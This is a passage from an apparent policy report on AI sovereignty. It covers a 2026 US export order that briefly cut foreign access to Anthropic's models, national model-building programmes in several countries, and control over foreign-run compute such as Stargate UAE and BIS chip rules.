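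More fundamentally, lawyers questioned whether Anthropic had exported anything. Rozenshtein distinguishes between the model's weights, its answers and access to the running model. Weights are clearly technology, but a hosted model's weights stay on the developer's machines, so controlling them would affect only foreign employees who handle them. Some answers might count as technology, such as those containing the information needed to build software for a cyberattack, and that would be a reason to block those answers. A ban on all foreign access is easier to defend if every exchange with the model is an export, or if Anthropic's filters are too weak to stop the dangerous answers.

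The Commerce Department had taken the opposite view of remote access in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, when it told companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give the department power over remote use. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators thought the department lacked this power.

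Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best reply the government could make, which is that access allows distillation and so gives away part of the technology. The essay answers that programmers can laboriously work out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is good, but it may understate how well distillation works. Chinese developers have almost certainly used distillation to close much of the gap with American models, according to the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026).

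An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. His legal case was weak, but foreign users had still lost access because he had threatened criminal penalties and Anthropic had complied within hours.

Hosting also makes such controls easier to enforce than older controls on software. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) notes that the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s but failed because people could copy the programs freely. Fable 5 couldn't spread this way because nobody outside Anthropic had a copy.

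### Who lost access

The first foreigners affected worked for Anthropic. Some of the researchers who could have repaired the safeguards were not American, so a strict reading of the order would have kept them from the model they needed to fix. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, compared keeping the controls to telling the company to stop developing models, and so correctly predicted a quick settlement. Anthropic's reliance on foreign staff may not protect foreign customers in future. The letter of 26 June showed how to exempt foreign staff while leaving foreign customers cut off, and an order written that way from the start would be much easier for the United States to maintain.

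The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). This was true, but they had had the model for only three days, and Key judges the disruption minimal for that reason. Birchall (2026), in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, writes that European executives were unsettled to learn that a foreign government could cut off access without warning or appeal. Solicitors Journal advises lawyers to review the clauses on suspension and export controls in AI contracts, though such clauses can only settle who pays for an interruption, not restore access to the model.

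British newspapers reported that Keir Starmer's government asked for an exemption. A source quoted in City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* gave the request "zero chance". A Russian summary of the coverage, vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable* (2026), adds that an American official called exemptions even for G7 allies completely illogical. It also reports that Starmer's spokesman denied the government had made any such request. The exemptions granted on 26 June went to American institutions.

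The European Commission said the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, raised the matter with the Trump administration. European and American officials also discussed a "trusted partner" scheme, but TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* found no commitment from Washington. The EU's rules for AI developers, among the most extensive in the world, let it put conditions on what Anthropic sells in Europe but gave it no way to make an American company keep serving Europeans against an American order.

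### Two months' wait for Mythos

The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was among the users cut off. ENISA had only just gained access; on 28 May Commission officials were still on their way to San Francisco to ask for Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that Anthropic had told the Commission ENISA could join Project Glasswing. Shamir estimates that the EU waited about two months after a small group of American organisations first received the model.

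That is roughly three times as long as the cut-off, and it happened without any export control. Anthropic had a scarce and dangerous product and chose whom to trust with it first. There is a sound safety argument for starting with a few organisations, since every additional user is another possible leak. A few well-placed users can also protect many others. When an American company uses Mythos to repair a widely used operating system, a bank in Milan that installs the update is safer too. But nobody in California will check the software the bank wrote itself, and the bank has to hope that attackers don't get a comparable tool before its defenders do.

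A government that worries only about sudden cut-offs will miss this slower kind of exclusion. A fallback system protects a service that already runs on AI, but a country that gets new models late needs to negotiate an early-access agreement before the next model appears.

### Was it a kill switch?

The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, believes the American order of June 2026 made a much-discussed threat real. It sees the order as part of a series. It says that Adobe, the American software company, suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 after an executive order by President Trump. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has been under American sanctions since 2025 and can no longer use American digital services.

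Both earlier cases resulted from sanctions, which governments use to punish or change the conduct of a particular country or person. Lutnick's order contained no demands of France or Britain. It therefore shows that Washington can cut allies off from a model and will accept harm to them as a side effect, but not that it will use AI to coerce them. The judge's case is better evidence of coercion, although it concerns one man and ordinary software. The Council itself thinks a large or lasting cut-off of traditional services, such as cloud hosting, is unlikely.

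France has attracted large investments in data centres, and the Council concedes that this may help in negotiations with Washington. But it argues that hosting data and computing power on French soil would not have kept an American service running. The order applied to every destination, and a company that obeys American law can switch off its model in Marseille as easily as in Virginia. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish three levels of control over compute, and in this case the outcome depended on the operator's nationality, not the data centre's location.

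Shamir, an analyst at the research institute RAND Europe, wrote a week into the ban that Europe was not much worse off, with cyber defence the main exception. Most work in the European economy did not need Anthropic's best model, GPT-5.5 was still on sale, and open-weight models were only months behind. European administrations had also not yet built American models deeply into their services.

Shamir and the Council disagree less than their tone suggests, because Shamir is measuring the damage in June and the Council is worried about the next cut-off. Both want Europe to develop its own frontier models. Shamir's estimate of the damage seems right, but two of his reasons for it will weaken. More ministries will build on the models as they improve, and a second American supplier is a safe alternative only while the US government doesn't restrict it. On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption,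 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had approved.

### What an episode of under three weeks can establish

The cut-off showed that the American executive can withdraw a hosted model from the whole world within hours, on contested legal authority, and that the developer will comply. Neither being an American ally nor having expertise exempted a country. Britain lost access even though its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

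The episode reveals much less about how often cut-offs will happen. If they have occurred at random and at a steady rate since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, one event in about three and a half years is consistent, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with any rate from one in 140 years to three every two years. In the insurance example, an 18-day cut-off justified the imaginary country's fallback only if the chance of one in a given year was above one in six, and this range includes rates above and below that threshold. Politics is a better guide than this arithmetic, and it suggests a higher risk than before, because officials have now used the power once and faced few consequences. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile, which makes any forecast less reliable.

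The episode also doesn't show how much a cut-off would harm a country that already depends on a model. Fable 5 was available only from Tuesday to Friday, which was too short a time for a hospital to rebuild its systems around it. Most users could return to whatever they had used on Monday, so the outage did them almost no harm. Security teams using Mythos 5 had nothing comparable to return to and waited two weeks if they were on Lutnick's list, or longer if they were not. The June cut-off provides almost no evidence of how much harm an order covering every American model would do after a country had spent five years building on them.

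### Which capabilities would have helped

The table compares arrangements a government might have had in place on 12 June. The judgements are based on the terms of the order and the abilities of the models then available.

| Capability | For an ordinary user of Fable 5 | For a security team using Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| American-run model in a data centre at home | None | None |
| Contract with a second American developer | Good substitute | Weak substitute |
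| Open-weight model on the country's own machines | Adequate for most tasks | Finds simpler flaws only |
| Home-built model at the frontier | Full substitute | Full substitute, if equally good at security work |
| Staff who can test frontier models | No direct help | No direct help, but quicker judgement of the substitutes |

For ordinary users, the cheap measures would have been enough. The simplest was a contract with OpenAI, but that leaves a country exposed to another order from the United States. An open-weight model offers more protection, provided that the country has machines to run it and people who have practised the switch. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the best Chinese models do most of what Fable 5 does.

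The EU's Action Plan of 7 July provides for contingency measures in case a company or a foreign authority withdraws a model, according to Sevenard and Cook (2026) in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*. They object that a plan for losing access is no substitute for a model that nobody else can switch off. They are right about Mythos 5, which had no equal outside the United States. For most other uses, a tested replacement would have kept the service going, and Europe could have had one in June without training its own model.

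## What have countries that build their own models produced?

Several governments were paying for their own models before the June 2026 order. Britain, France, India, South Korea, Switzerland and Singapore have taken quite different approaches, and by late 2026 all but Britain had produced a general-purpose model. None of these models equals the best American ones, though how much that matters depends on what each government wanted its model for.

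### Training from scratch or adapting

A team that trains from scratch starts with random weights and chooses everything itself, including the data, the model's design and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the fragments ("tokens") a model reads. A team that adapts an existing model downloads one with open weights, continues its pre-training on local text and then does its own post-training. If this goes well, the model gets better at the local language and keeps most of its other abilities.

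Adapting an existing model takes far less computing than training a new one. In *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), Lu, Xu and colleagues, some of whom helped build the Swiss and Singaporean models, list the computing various models needed in GPU hours. One GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour. Switzerland's largest model, which has 70 billion weights, took about 6 million GPU hours. Singapore adapted an American model of the same size in about 76,000, roughly an eightieth as many, because Meta, the American company that makes the Llama models, had already used about 6.4 million GPU hours to train one that large. Such figures often cover only the final training run, and earlier experiments can multiply the total by up to four.

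Singapore has both trained models from scratch and adapted foreign ones. Its first SEA-LION models, released in late 2023, were small and trained from scratch, because the team wanted to learn how to do it and the licence of Meta's first Llama model ruled out commercial use. By the second version, several good open models had looser licences, and the leading developers were training on more text than a government team could legally obtain. Singapore has adapted foreign models ever since. Its neighbours have done much the same. *OpenSeal* (2026) lists the region's notable models and finds that all of them started from someone else's open weights.

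Switzerland's new public supercomputer, Alps, with about 11,000 advanced chips, let Swiss universities test whether they could train a large model at all. The universities also wanted a model trained only on data whose owners had not objected, which is impossible to guarantee when someone else has trained the model on undisclosed text.

| Country | Developer and owner | Public support | Origin of the main models | Users |
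|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Cosine, private | 500,000 GPU hours | From scratch, unfinished | None yet |
| France | Mistral, private | Partnership with the French and German governments | From scratch | Public administrations (planned) |
| India | Sarvam, private; BharatGen, a publicly funded non-profit | About $240m committed to 12 teams | From scratch | Developers, some public bodies |
| South Korea | LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, all private | Chips worth about $90m; $3.5bn more proposed | Built at home under an independence rule | A web portal, industry, government offices |
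| Switzerland | Public universities and a public computing centre | About 6m GPU hours for the largest model | From scratch | Anyone, through a free service |
| Singapore | AI Singapore, state-backed | About 76,000 GPU hours for one 70-billion-weight model | Foreign open-weight models | Developers across the region |

### Money announced and money spent

Most of the £500 million for Britain's Sovereign AI Unit was never meant for a national model. The unit works like a venture capital fund. It opened in April 2026 with a stake in Callosum, which makes software for running AI across different kinds of chips, and gave supercomputer time to six other start-ups, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. Its second investment was in Ineffable Intelligence, led by the former Google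 DeepMind researcher David Silver. Computer Weekly's *Government funds self-learning AI company* reports that the unit usually invests between £1 million and £10 million and that the government won't disclose individual amounts. Even ten investments of £10 million would commit only a fifth of the fund. In November the unit backed Fractile, a chip designer, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). It backed a defence company later that month.

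Cosine, the start-up that is supposed to build Britain's model, was awarded 500,000 GPU hours on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer, according to Tech.eu's *Cosine goes from benchmark leader to cornerstone of UK sovereign AI strategy* (2026), which values the time at millions of pounds.

India's mission has a budget of ₹10,372 crore (a crore is ten million), or roughly $1.14 billion. It spent only about $20 million in its first financial year, according to Mint's *BharatGen is India’s highest-funded AI entity after receiving $112 mn from govt*. By mid-2026 it had committed about $240 million in chip access and grants to twelve teams. In September 2025 the government approved 13,642 Nvidia chips for BharatGen, a consortium led by the public university IIT Bombay. BharatGen's founding director later said in Mint's *India must build foundational AI models or risk becoming a mere consumer* that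 it had received access to 1,400. The rest may come in stages, but the number approved was almost ten times the number BharatGen had received.

South Korea's government runs a competition in which it lends chips to companies and eliminates some of the companies every few months. Three teams remain, and each is due to get about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, support worth 120 billion won (about $90 million) in all, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *독파모, LG·SK·업스테이지 ‘3파전’*. The government also plans a far larger programme, which would put 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) into a frontier model from March 2027. Of this, 3.9 trillion would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's newest chips and the rest for training data, according to Nam's *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026). Parliament has to approve the 2027 budget in December before anyone can apply, according to The Standard's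 *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model*.

France is the exception because Mistral is a commercial developer that sells to governments and other customers. In November 2025 the French and German governments announced a partnership with Mistral and the German software company SAP to provide AI for public administration. Lu and colleagues describe the arrangement as a hybrid of buying and building, in which a company supplies the model but the system runs in European data centres under a board of European nationals.

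### How far behind the frontier

South Korea has the best results and the best measurements, which come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score on several difficult tests. In January 2026 the top Korean model scored 32 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 51. By August a Korean model scored 47 and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 63, according to 이, in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*. The best Korean score rose from 63% of the leader's to 75% in seven months.

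That is real progress, but the competition's target was about 95% of the performance of the world's top systems, or a score of 60 on this index. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks* reports that the vice-minister in charge, Ryu Je-myung, also said the gap had widened since Anthropic's Mythos appeared in April. His statement seems to conflict with the index, possibly because the August comparison was with Claude Opus 5, while the ministry may have been alarmed by restricted models like Mythos. About ten industry experts whom the ministry consulted in May and June reportedly agreed that catching up needed investment on an entirely different scale.

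In August, after a close contest, the ministry also eliminated the start-up behind Motif 3, the competition's highest-scoring model with 47 points. Benchmarks counted for 40 of the 100 points in the ministry's assessment, expert opinion for 35 and users' opinion for 25, and Motif did a little worse on usefulness. In January the ministry had dropped Naver Cloud, which passed the benchmarks but failed the test of independence, according to Digital Today's *Govt launches repechage for sovereign AI foundation model project after first review*. Each rule is reasonable, because a government should want a model that people will use and that is really its own. But if the aim is to approach the frontier, eliminating the team that came closest works against it, and the ministry has since admitted that picking a few winners may be the wrong method.

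The same index allows a rough comparison with other countries' models. In August only American, Chinese and Korean models scored above 40. All four Korean models, the lowest of which scored about 31, were ahead of the main European and Canadian ones, according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*. Mistral is France's leading developer, so its best model presumably scored below 31, less than half of Claude Opus 5's score. Size alone doesn't explain this, because Mistral Large 3, from late 2025, has 675 billion weights, about as many as SK Telecom's entry in the Korean competition.

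Switzerland aimed instead for a fully open model, Apertus. The universities behind it publish the training data, code and recipe as well as the weights. The first version, released in September 2025, was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that fully open models still trail open-weight ones. But their smaller model, with 8 billion weights, leads fully open models of its size on general knowledge and on questions about different cultures. It also followed instructions better than every model they compared it with, including open-weight ones. Unlike the first version, the new one can interpret images and sound.

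India's models are mostly small. BharatGen's Param-2 has 17 billion weights, and EKA-1, which the government unveiled in November 2026, has 26 billion. Sarvam, a start-up, has trained a larger model with 105 billion. Both Sarvam and BharatGen say they plan to train models with a trillion weights.

Britain's Lumen Sovereign doesn't exist yet. Cosine announced it in June 2026 with a coalition that included BAE Systems, HSBC and BT, promising a "frontier" model for sensitive industries by the end of the year. The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE* notes that the partners had signed memoranda, not contracts, and that Isambard-AI runs on American chips. In late October techUK's *Sovereign AI for Central Government*, which promotes one of the partners, still described the model as in development. Cosine's award of 500,000 GPU hours is a twelfth of what the largest Apertus model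 took. Unless Cosine has since obtained much more computing power, it could train a modest specialist model from scratch, which might suit a defence company well, but not a frontier model.

### Do national models do better in national languages?

If local models have an advantage anywhere, it should be in languages that the big developers neglect. The best figures come from AI Singapore, the state-backed group that builds SEA-LION. In September 2026 it released version 4.8, which adapts two of Nvidia's open Nemotron 3 models, and tested it on SEA-HELM, a set of tests covering seven South-East Asian languages. The tests include following instructions, reasoning, understanding text and knowledge of local culture. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) gives these overall scores:

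| Model | Before adaptation | After adaptation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (30 billion weights) | 46.06 | 51.57 | 5.51 |
| Larger (120 billion weights) | 49.30 | 63.44 | 14.14 |

Adaptation works, at least on these tests. The larger model improved most in Tamil and Burmese. It also gained more than the smaller one despite being trained on less than a quarter as much new text (33.5 billion tokens against 150 billion), so the amount of local text can't fully explain the gains. Part of the improvement probably comes from post-training, when a stronger "teacher" model graded SEA-LION's answers and supplied replacements.

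However, the comparison is with Nvidia's unadapted models, so a hospital in Yangon couldn't use it to choose between SEA-LION and Google's latest model. Teams also tend to get better at what they measure, and AI Singapore's team helped create the test because nobody else had made good ones for languages such as Lao and Khmer.

Other claims are weaker. UDN's *韓國自主AI模型3團隊晉級 拚美中以外替代選項* reports South Korea's science ministry as saying that SK Telecom's model was at the top of its comparison group in Korean, but no scores accompany the claim. Lu and colleagues say that ILMU, a Malaysian model, outperforms global models on tests in Malay, citing the developer's own website. None of these results shows that a national model has beaten a frontier model of the same date in the national language. One may well have done so in a language with little text online. But frontier models improve in most languages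 as they improve generally, so such a lead could disappear with the next release.

The tests may stay useful longer than the models. A ministry with a good test of Khmer can use it every year to choose among foreign models, and as evidence when it complains to a developer that a new version has got worse. Writing a test takes patient work by native speakers but doesn't require a supercomputer.

Law is another field where local knowledge should help, since a general model may answer a question about tenancy in Cardiff using Californian law. Researchers at Imperial College London and the publisher Thomson Reuters improved an open model with the publisher's own legal and professional material. *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach* reports that the model became particularly good at specialist work and kept its general abilities. New York City spent more than $600,000 on a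 chatbot to explain its rules, but shut it down because the advice was unreliable. For legal questions, Lu and colleagues suggest retrieval, in which software looks up the relevant statute and gives it to the model along with the question. Retrieval works with any capable model, foreign or domestic, and can be updated the day the law changes.

### What adaptation leaves in foreign hands

When Singapore adapted Llama, it trained the model on about 200 billion tokens of text, on top of the more than 15 trillion Meta had already used. Meta therefore chose roughly 99% of the finished model's training text. Developers of open-weight models rarely publish that text, so a country adapting one can test how it answers questions about, say, a disputed border, but can't search the text to find out why. Further training can correct the answers someone thought to check, but the rest stay as the foreign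 developer left them.

The design is foreign too, including the tokenizer, which splits text into the tokens the model processes. A tokenizer built mainly for English has few entries for other scripts, so it breaks their words into many small fragments. The one SEA-LION inherited from Nvidia's smaller model needs about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as Singapore's own earlier tokenizer did. A document in these languages therefore takes far more computing to process, and the model can process much less of it at once. Switching back to the old tokenizer would require retraining parts of the model, because it has learned separate weights for each entry in the current one.

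SEA-LION's developers must repeat the adaptation for each new base model, and they rely on foreign companies to supply those models. They have used models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and Nvidia, so they don't depend on any one supplier, but all four are American or Chinese. If these companies stopped publishing weights, Singapore could keep using the copies it has, but they would gradually become outdated.

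Training a model from scratch removes most of these dependencies but not the need for foreign chips. Two of India's new models, for example, were trained on Google's processors.

### Languages, skills and a working fallback

These programmes have made more progress on language coverage than on the other aims governments gave for them. Apertus and SEA-LION both cover many neglected languages. India's science minister told parliament in February 2026 that BharatGen already had speech and vision in 15 of the country's 22 official languages and would finish text models in all 22 that month (Kanchwala, 2026, *BharatGen AI To Complete Text Models In 22 Indian Languages This Month*). It is much harder to find out how good the models are in the smaller languages than how many languages they cover.

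The programmes have also trained people. Apertus 1.5 has more than 100 credited contributors from eight Swiss institutions, and Singapore built its first models mainly to gain this experience. Lu and colleagues argue that a country that waits builds up "capability debt", because people learn to run large training jobs by doing it and making mistakes. But a country may not keep these skills, since engineers won't stay with an employer that runs out of money, even if its chips are subsidised. In India's programme, Sarvam has raised $234 million from investors in a single round, but some other teams have raised only a few million dollars each, according to Financial Express' *AI mission startups face funding gap*.

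Getting people to use the models is harder. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had 88% of the market for selling model access to businesses in 2025, according to figures that Lu and colleagues cite. Neither Singapore nor Switzerland makes anyone use the national model. South Korea has tried hardest to encourage use, by scoring its models on usefulness. Upstage is putting its model into the web portal Daum, and Korean models already help with work such as analysing court precedents and reviewing research budgets. Taylor and Tan's *Public AI is the new multilateralism* describes the coalition of public computing centres and cloud companies, including Amazon, that makes Apertus free to use online.

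India offers the most instructive case of a fallback. In November 2026 Sarvam, which had trained its own model with public help, started selling access to Chinese open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and others, running them on chips in India that it had bought privately. Critics accused it of misusing its subsidy. NDTV's *No Misuse Of IndiaAI Support By Sarvam AI* reports that the government found no misuse, and that S. Krishnan, the top official at the IT ministry, said government departments also run open-weight models because this keeps data in the country.

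Sarvam's customers were getting something close to the cheap fallback discussed earlier, an open-weight model on local machines, though the critics had a point about symbolism. The national model adds protection in case good foreign weights stop being free. For most users who need a service to keep running this year, the foreign open-weight model is probably better.

Either kind of model needs chips to run on after training ends. Krishnan said that India's mission had so far subsidised only training and was still working out how to support inference. Until it does, Indian start-ups that build a fallback model with public help will have to run it without that help.

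## Who controls AI infrastructure that a country hosts but foreign firms supply?

A government that wants somewhere to run a fallback model can buy and operate its own machines, as Switzerland has, or invite foreign companies to build infrastructure in the country. Inviting them brings in money and expertise but divides control among several parties. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* defines control as the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and act on those decisions within local limits. At each layer of the stack, someone can switch the system off, inspect it, change it or refuse to supply the next version, and these powers often belong to different companies under different governments.

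### Counting regions, operators and chips

Hawkins and colleagues separate compute sovereignty into territory, operator and chip vendor. They counted the cloud "regions", or clusters of large, connected data centres, of nine companies with about 70% of the world market: three American (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and three European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud). ITPro reports that 132 of the 225 regions had AI chips and that those 132 were in just 33 countries, nine of which had only chips suited to inference. The EU had 27 AI regions, the United States 26 and China 22. Brazil was the only South American country with any, and South Africa the only African one.

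The EU has about as many AI regions on its territory as the United States, but this count gives small and enormous regions the same weight, and a region in the EU may belong to Amazon. The United States has a fifth of the AI regions but 54% of the world's computing capacity, according to an industry estimate that Richardson and colleagues cite. Nvidia supplies most of the chips, wherever the region is. The count also leaves out public supercomputers like Switzerland's and, as the researchers acknowledge, smaller local cloud companies, so some countries have more of their own computing power than it suggests.

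Richardson and colleagues compared operators by the value of their projects instead. They collected data on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total value, and 56% of the value of projects described as being for AI. Chinese companies operated 5% of the total value, and other companies working in their own country operated 11%. The researchers could not identify the operator for the remaining 36%. Excluding that 36% would raise the American share to three-quarters. This is probably too high, because the team started from a list of well-known cloud companies, so any operator they missed is more likely to be small and local. Their data end in 2024, before several of the largest projects.

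In 26 countries, American companies ran all the investment that could be linked to an operator. In eight others, Chinese companies did. Chinese operators were concentrated in Africa and South Asia, in countries such as Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh. China, like the United States, can make its companies hand over data they store abroad, so an African government that replaces an American operator with a Chinese one only changes which foreign state can demand its records.

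### Stargate UAE

G42, a state-backed Emirati AI company, is building the Stargate UAE data centre complex near Abu Dhabi, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to EnterpriseAM. Nvidia supplies the chips. The complex should eventually draw one gigawatt of power, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. Nellis reported for Reuters that the first phase would probably contain 100,000 Nvidia chips. Stargate is the first part of a campus that the UAE and the United States want to expand to five gigawatts.

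The UAE contributes land and electricity, which gives it some bargaining power. New American data centres can wait years for a grid connection, whereas Emirati state companies plan power stations and data centres together, as The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) explains. The UAE could also cut off the electricity, but that would stop the service for Emirati users as well as American ones.

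The host also has to defend the site. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April an Iranian military video named Stargate as a target. The National reports that by September the UAE was reworking the five-gigawatt plan into a network of smaller sites with air defences and some underground facilities. Stargate's first phase was still going ahead in late October, but its progress was unclear. Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of its Emirati zones. Keeping records at a single domestic site protects them from some foreign governments but leaves them vulnerable to physical attack.

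The US government decides who gets the chips. In November 2025 it approved large chip exports to the UAE on condition that the Emiratis gave security assurances and kept the chips in a "regulated technology environment". The first batch arrived in May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026). G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company had set up safeguards against chip diversion and unauthorised remote access, as reported in Ildenaro.it's *Tecnologia, per il campus di Abu Dhabi arrivano i chip di IA*. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, also keeps an officer in the UAE to watch for diversion.

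In July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced individual licences with a list of approved recipients. The table is based on the text of the rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence? | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | None |
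| G42 and its cloud division, Core42 | Yes | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Yes | None |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Only if BIS adds them to the list | – |

G42 and Core42 must apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by the end date. In EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), American export control experts said they had never seen such language and did not know how the two companies could comply. The companies might have to register in an American state, sell a majority stake to an American company, or put their most sensitive work under a separate American-controlled board. G42 has reportedly held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. If it did, the UAE would still host the data centres but would no longer have a national company running any on this scale.

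June Park, a political economist, expects Abu Dhabi to keep G42's status without restructuring the company. In EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026), Park predicts that G42's status will stay ambiguous as long as Washington sees commercial benefit and no evidence of risk. That seems plausible, and the ambiguity is useful to Washington because G42 can never be sure it has done enough. If the approval lapsed, G42 could keep running its installed chips but would need permission for new ones, while its American partners could continue importing. American companies would then own a growing share of the UAE's newest chips.

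Much of the computing capacity in the United Arab Emirates was always intended for foreign users. Middle East AI News reports that the country's May 2025 agreement with the United States allowed it to import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with 20% going directly to G42. The Emirati ambassador to Washington has said that American technology in Abu Dhabi could serve about half the world's population.

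The ambassador also said of the choice of American technology, "We are not hedging." Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a research organisation in Washington, thinks the Gulf states will gain autonomy over time by becoming part of America's computing network. Core42 is building data centres in New York and Minneapolis, and MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. These investments give Washington a reason to treat the UAE well, but they give Abu Dhabi little power to command anyone. No Gulf investor owns even 5% of Anthropic, for example, and the company would have to obey an American order whatever its shareholders wanted.

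### Control over chips after delivery

American export rules can limit whom a data centre serves, even if it owns its chips. Since 19 November 2026, BIS has required a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The restriction also covers companies based in Macau or in other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran, and their subsidiaries elsewhere. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how much arithmetic chips can do. About 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach that limit, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Stargate UAE's first phase is expected to have more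 than 100 times as many chips. BIS adds up the chips at linked sites, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work between connected data centres.

The restriction also covers machines already abroad. Suppose a Malaysian company owns 5,000 H100s and rents them to local hospitals. It would need American permission to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer instead, even though the chips would stay where they are. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that BIS expects exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers. Operators that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

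BIS cannot switch off the chips in Malaysia, however. An operator that ignores the deadline faces "future export restrictions", so the threat works only on companies that want to buy more American chips. Nearly all operators do, because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. An operator that could get equally good chips elsewhere would have much less to fear.

BIS's legal authority is in doubt for much the same reason as with the June letter to Anthropic. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the agency's earlier guidance also put renting out computing power outside the export rules.

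BIS (2026) says it wants to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get round its limits on chip exports. China does well on territory and operators in the Oxford study, but its developers rent American chips in Malaysia, probably because they cannot get enough good ones at home. The United States allows some advanced chips into China under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, which requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment and the buyer to screen its remote users. Chinese companies are investing in their own chips, which would reduce their country's dependence on American ones if they were good enough and available in sufficient numbers.

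The November rule also favours American operators. It introduced a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the sales. Microsoft can therefore expand a data centre in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian competitor. As in the UAE, a country that wants the newest chips quickly has a reason to let an American company own them.

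### Sovereign clouds and the CLOUD Act

Close European allies such as France do not need American licences for these chips at present. Much of the concern there is about the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data that an American company controls. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell several kinds of "sovereign cloud" in response, and Stanford HAI has compared how much difference each kind makes.

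In the simplest kind of sovereign cloud, an American company still owns and runs the service but adds technical controls. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud so that it cannot read the data it stores. This works well for an archive, but a language model must read a document to summarise it, so the customer has to let the system decrypt the text during processing. "Confidential computing" limits the exposure by decrypting data only inside a sealed part of the processor, though the customer must then trust the processor's designer.

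Encryption does not keep a service running either, since a company that cannot read a ministry's files can still cut off access to them. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their European services. Stanford HAI sees such promises as an admission that the companies remain under American jurisdiction. A lawsuit might eventually succeed, but Anthropic switched off its models within hours of receiving the June letter.

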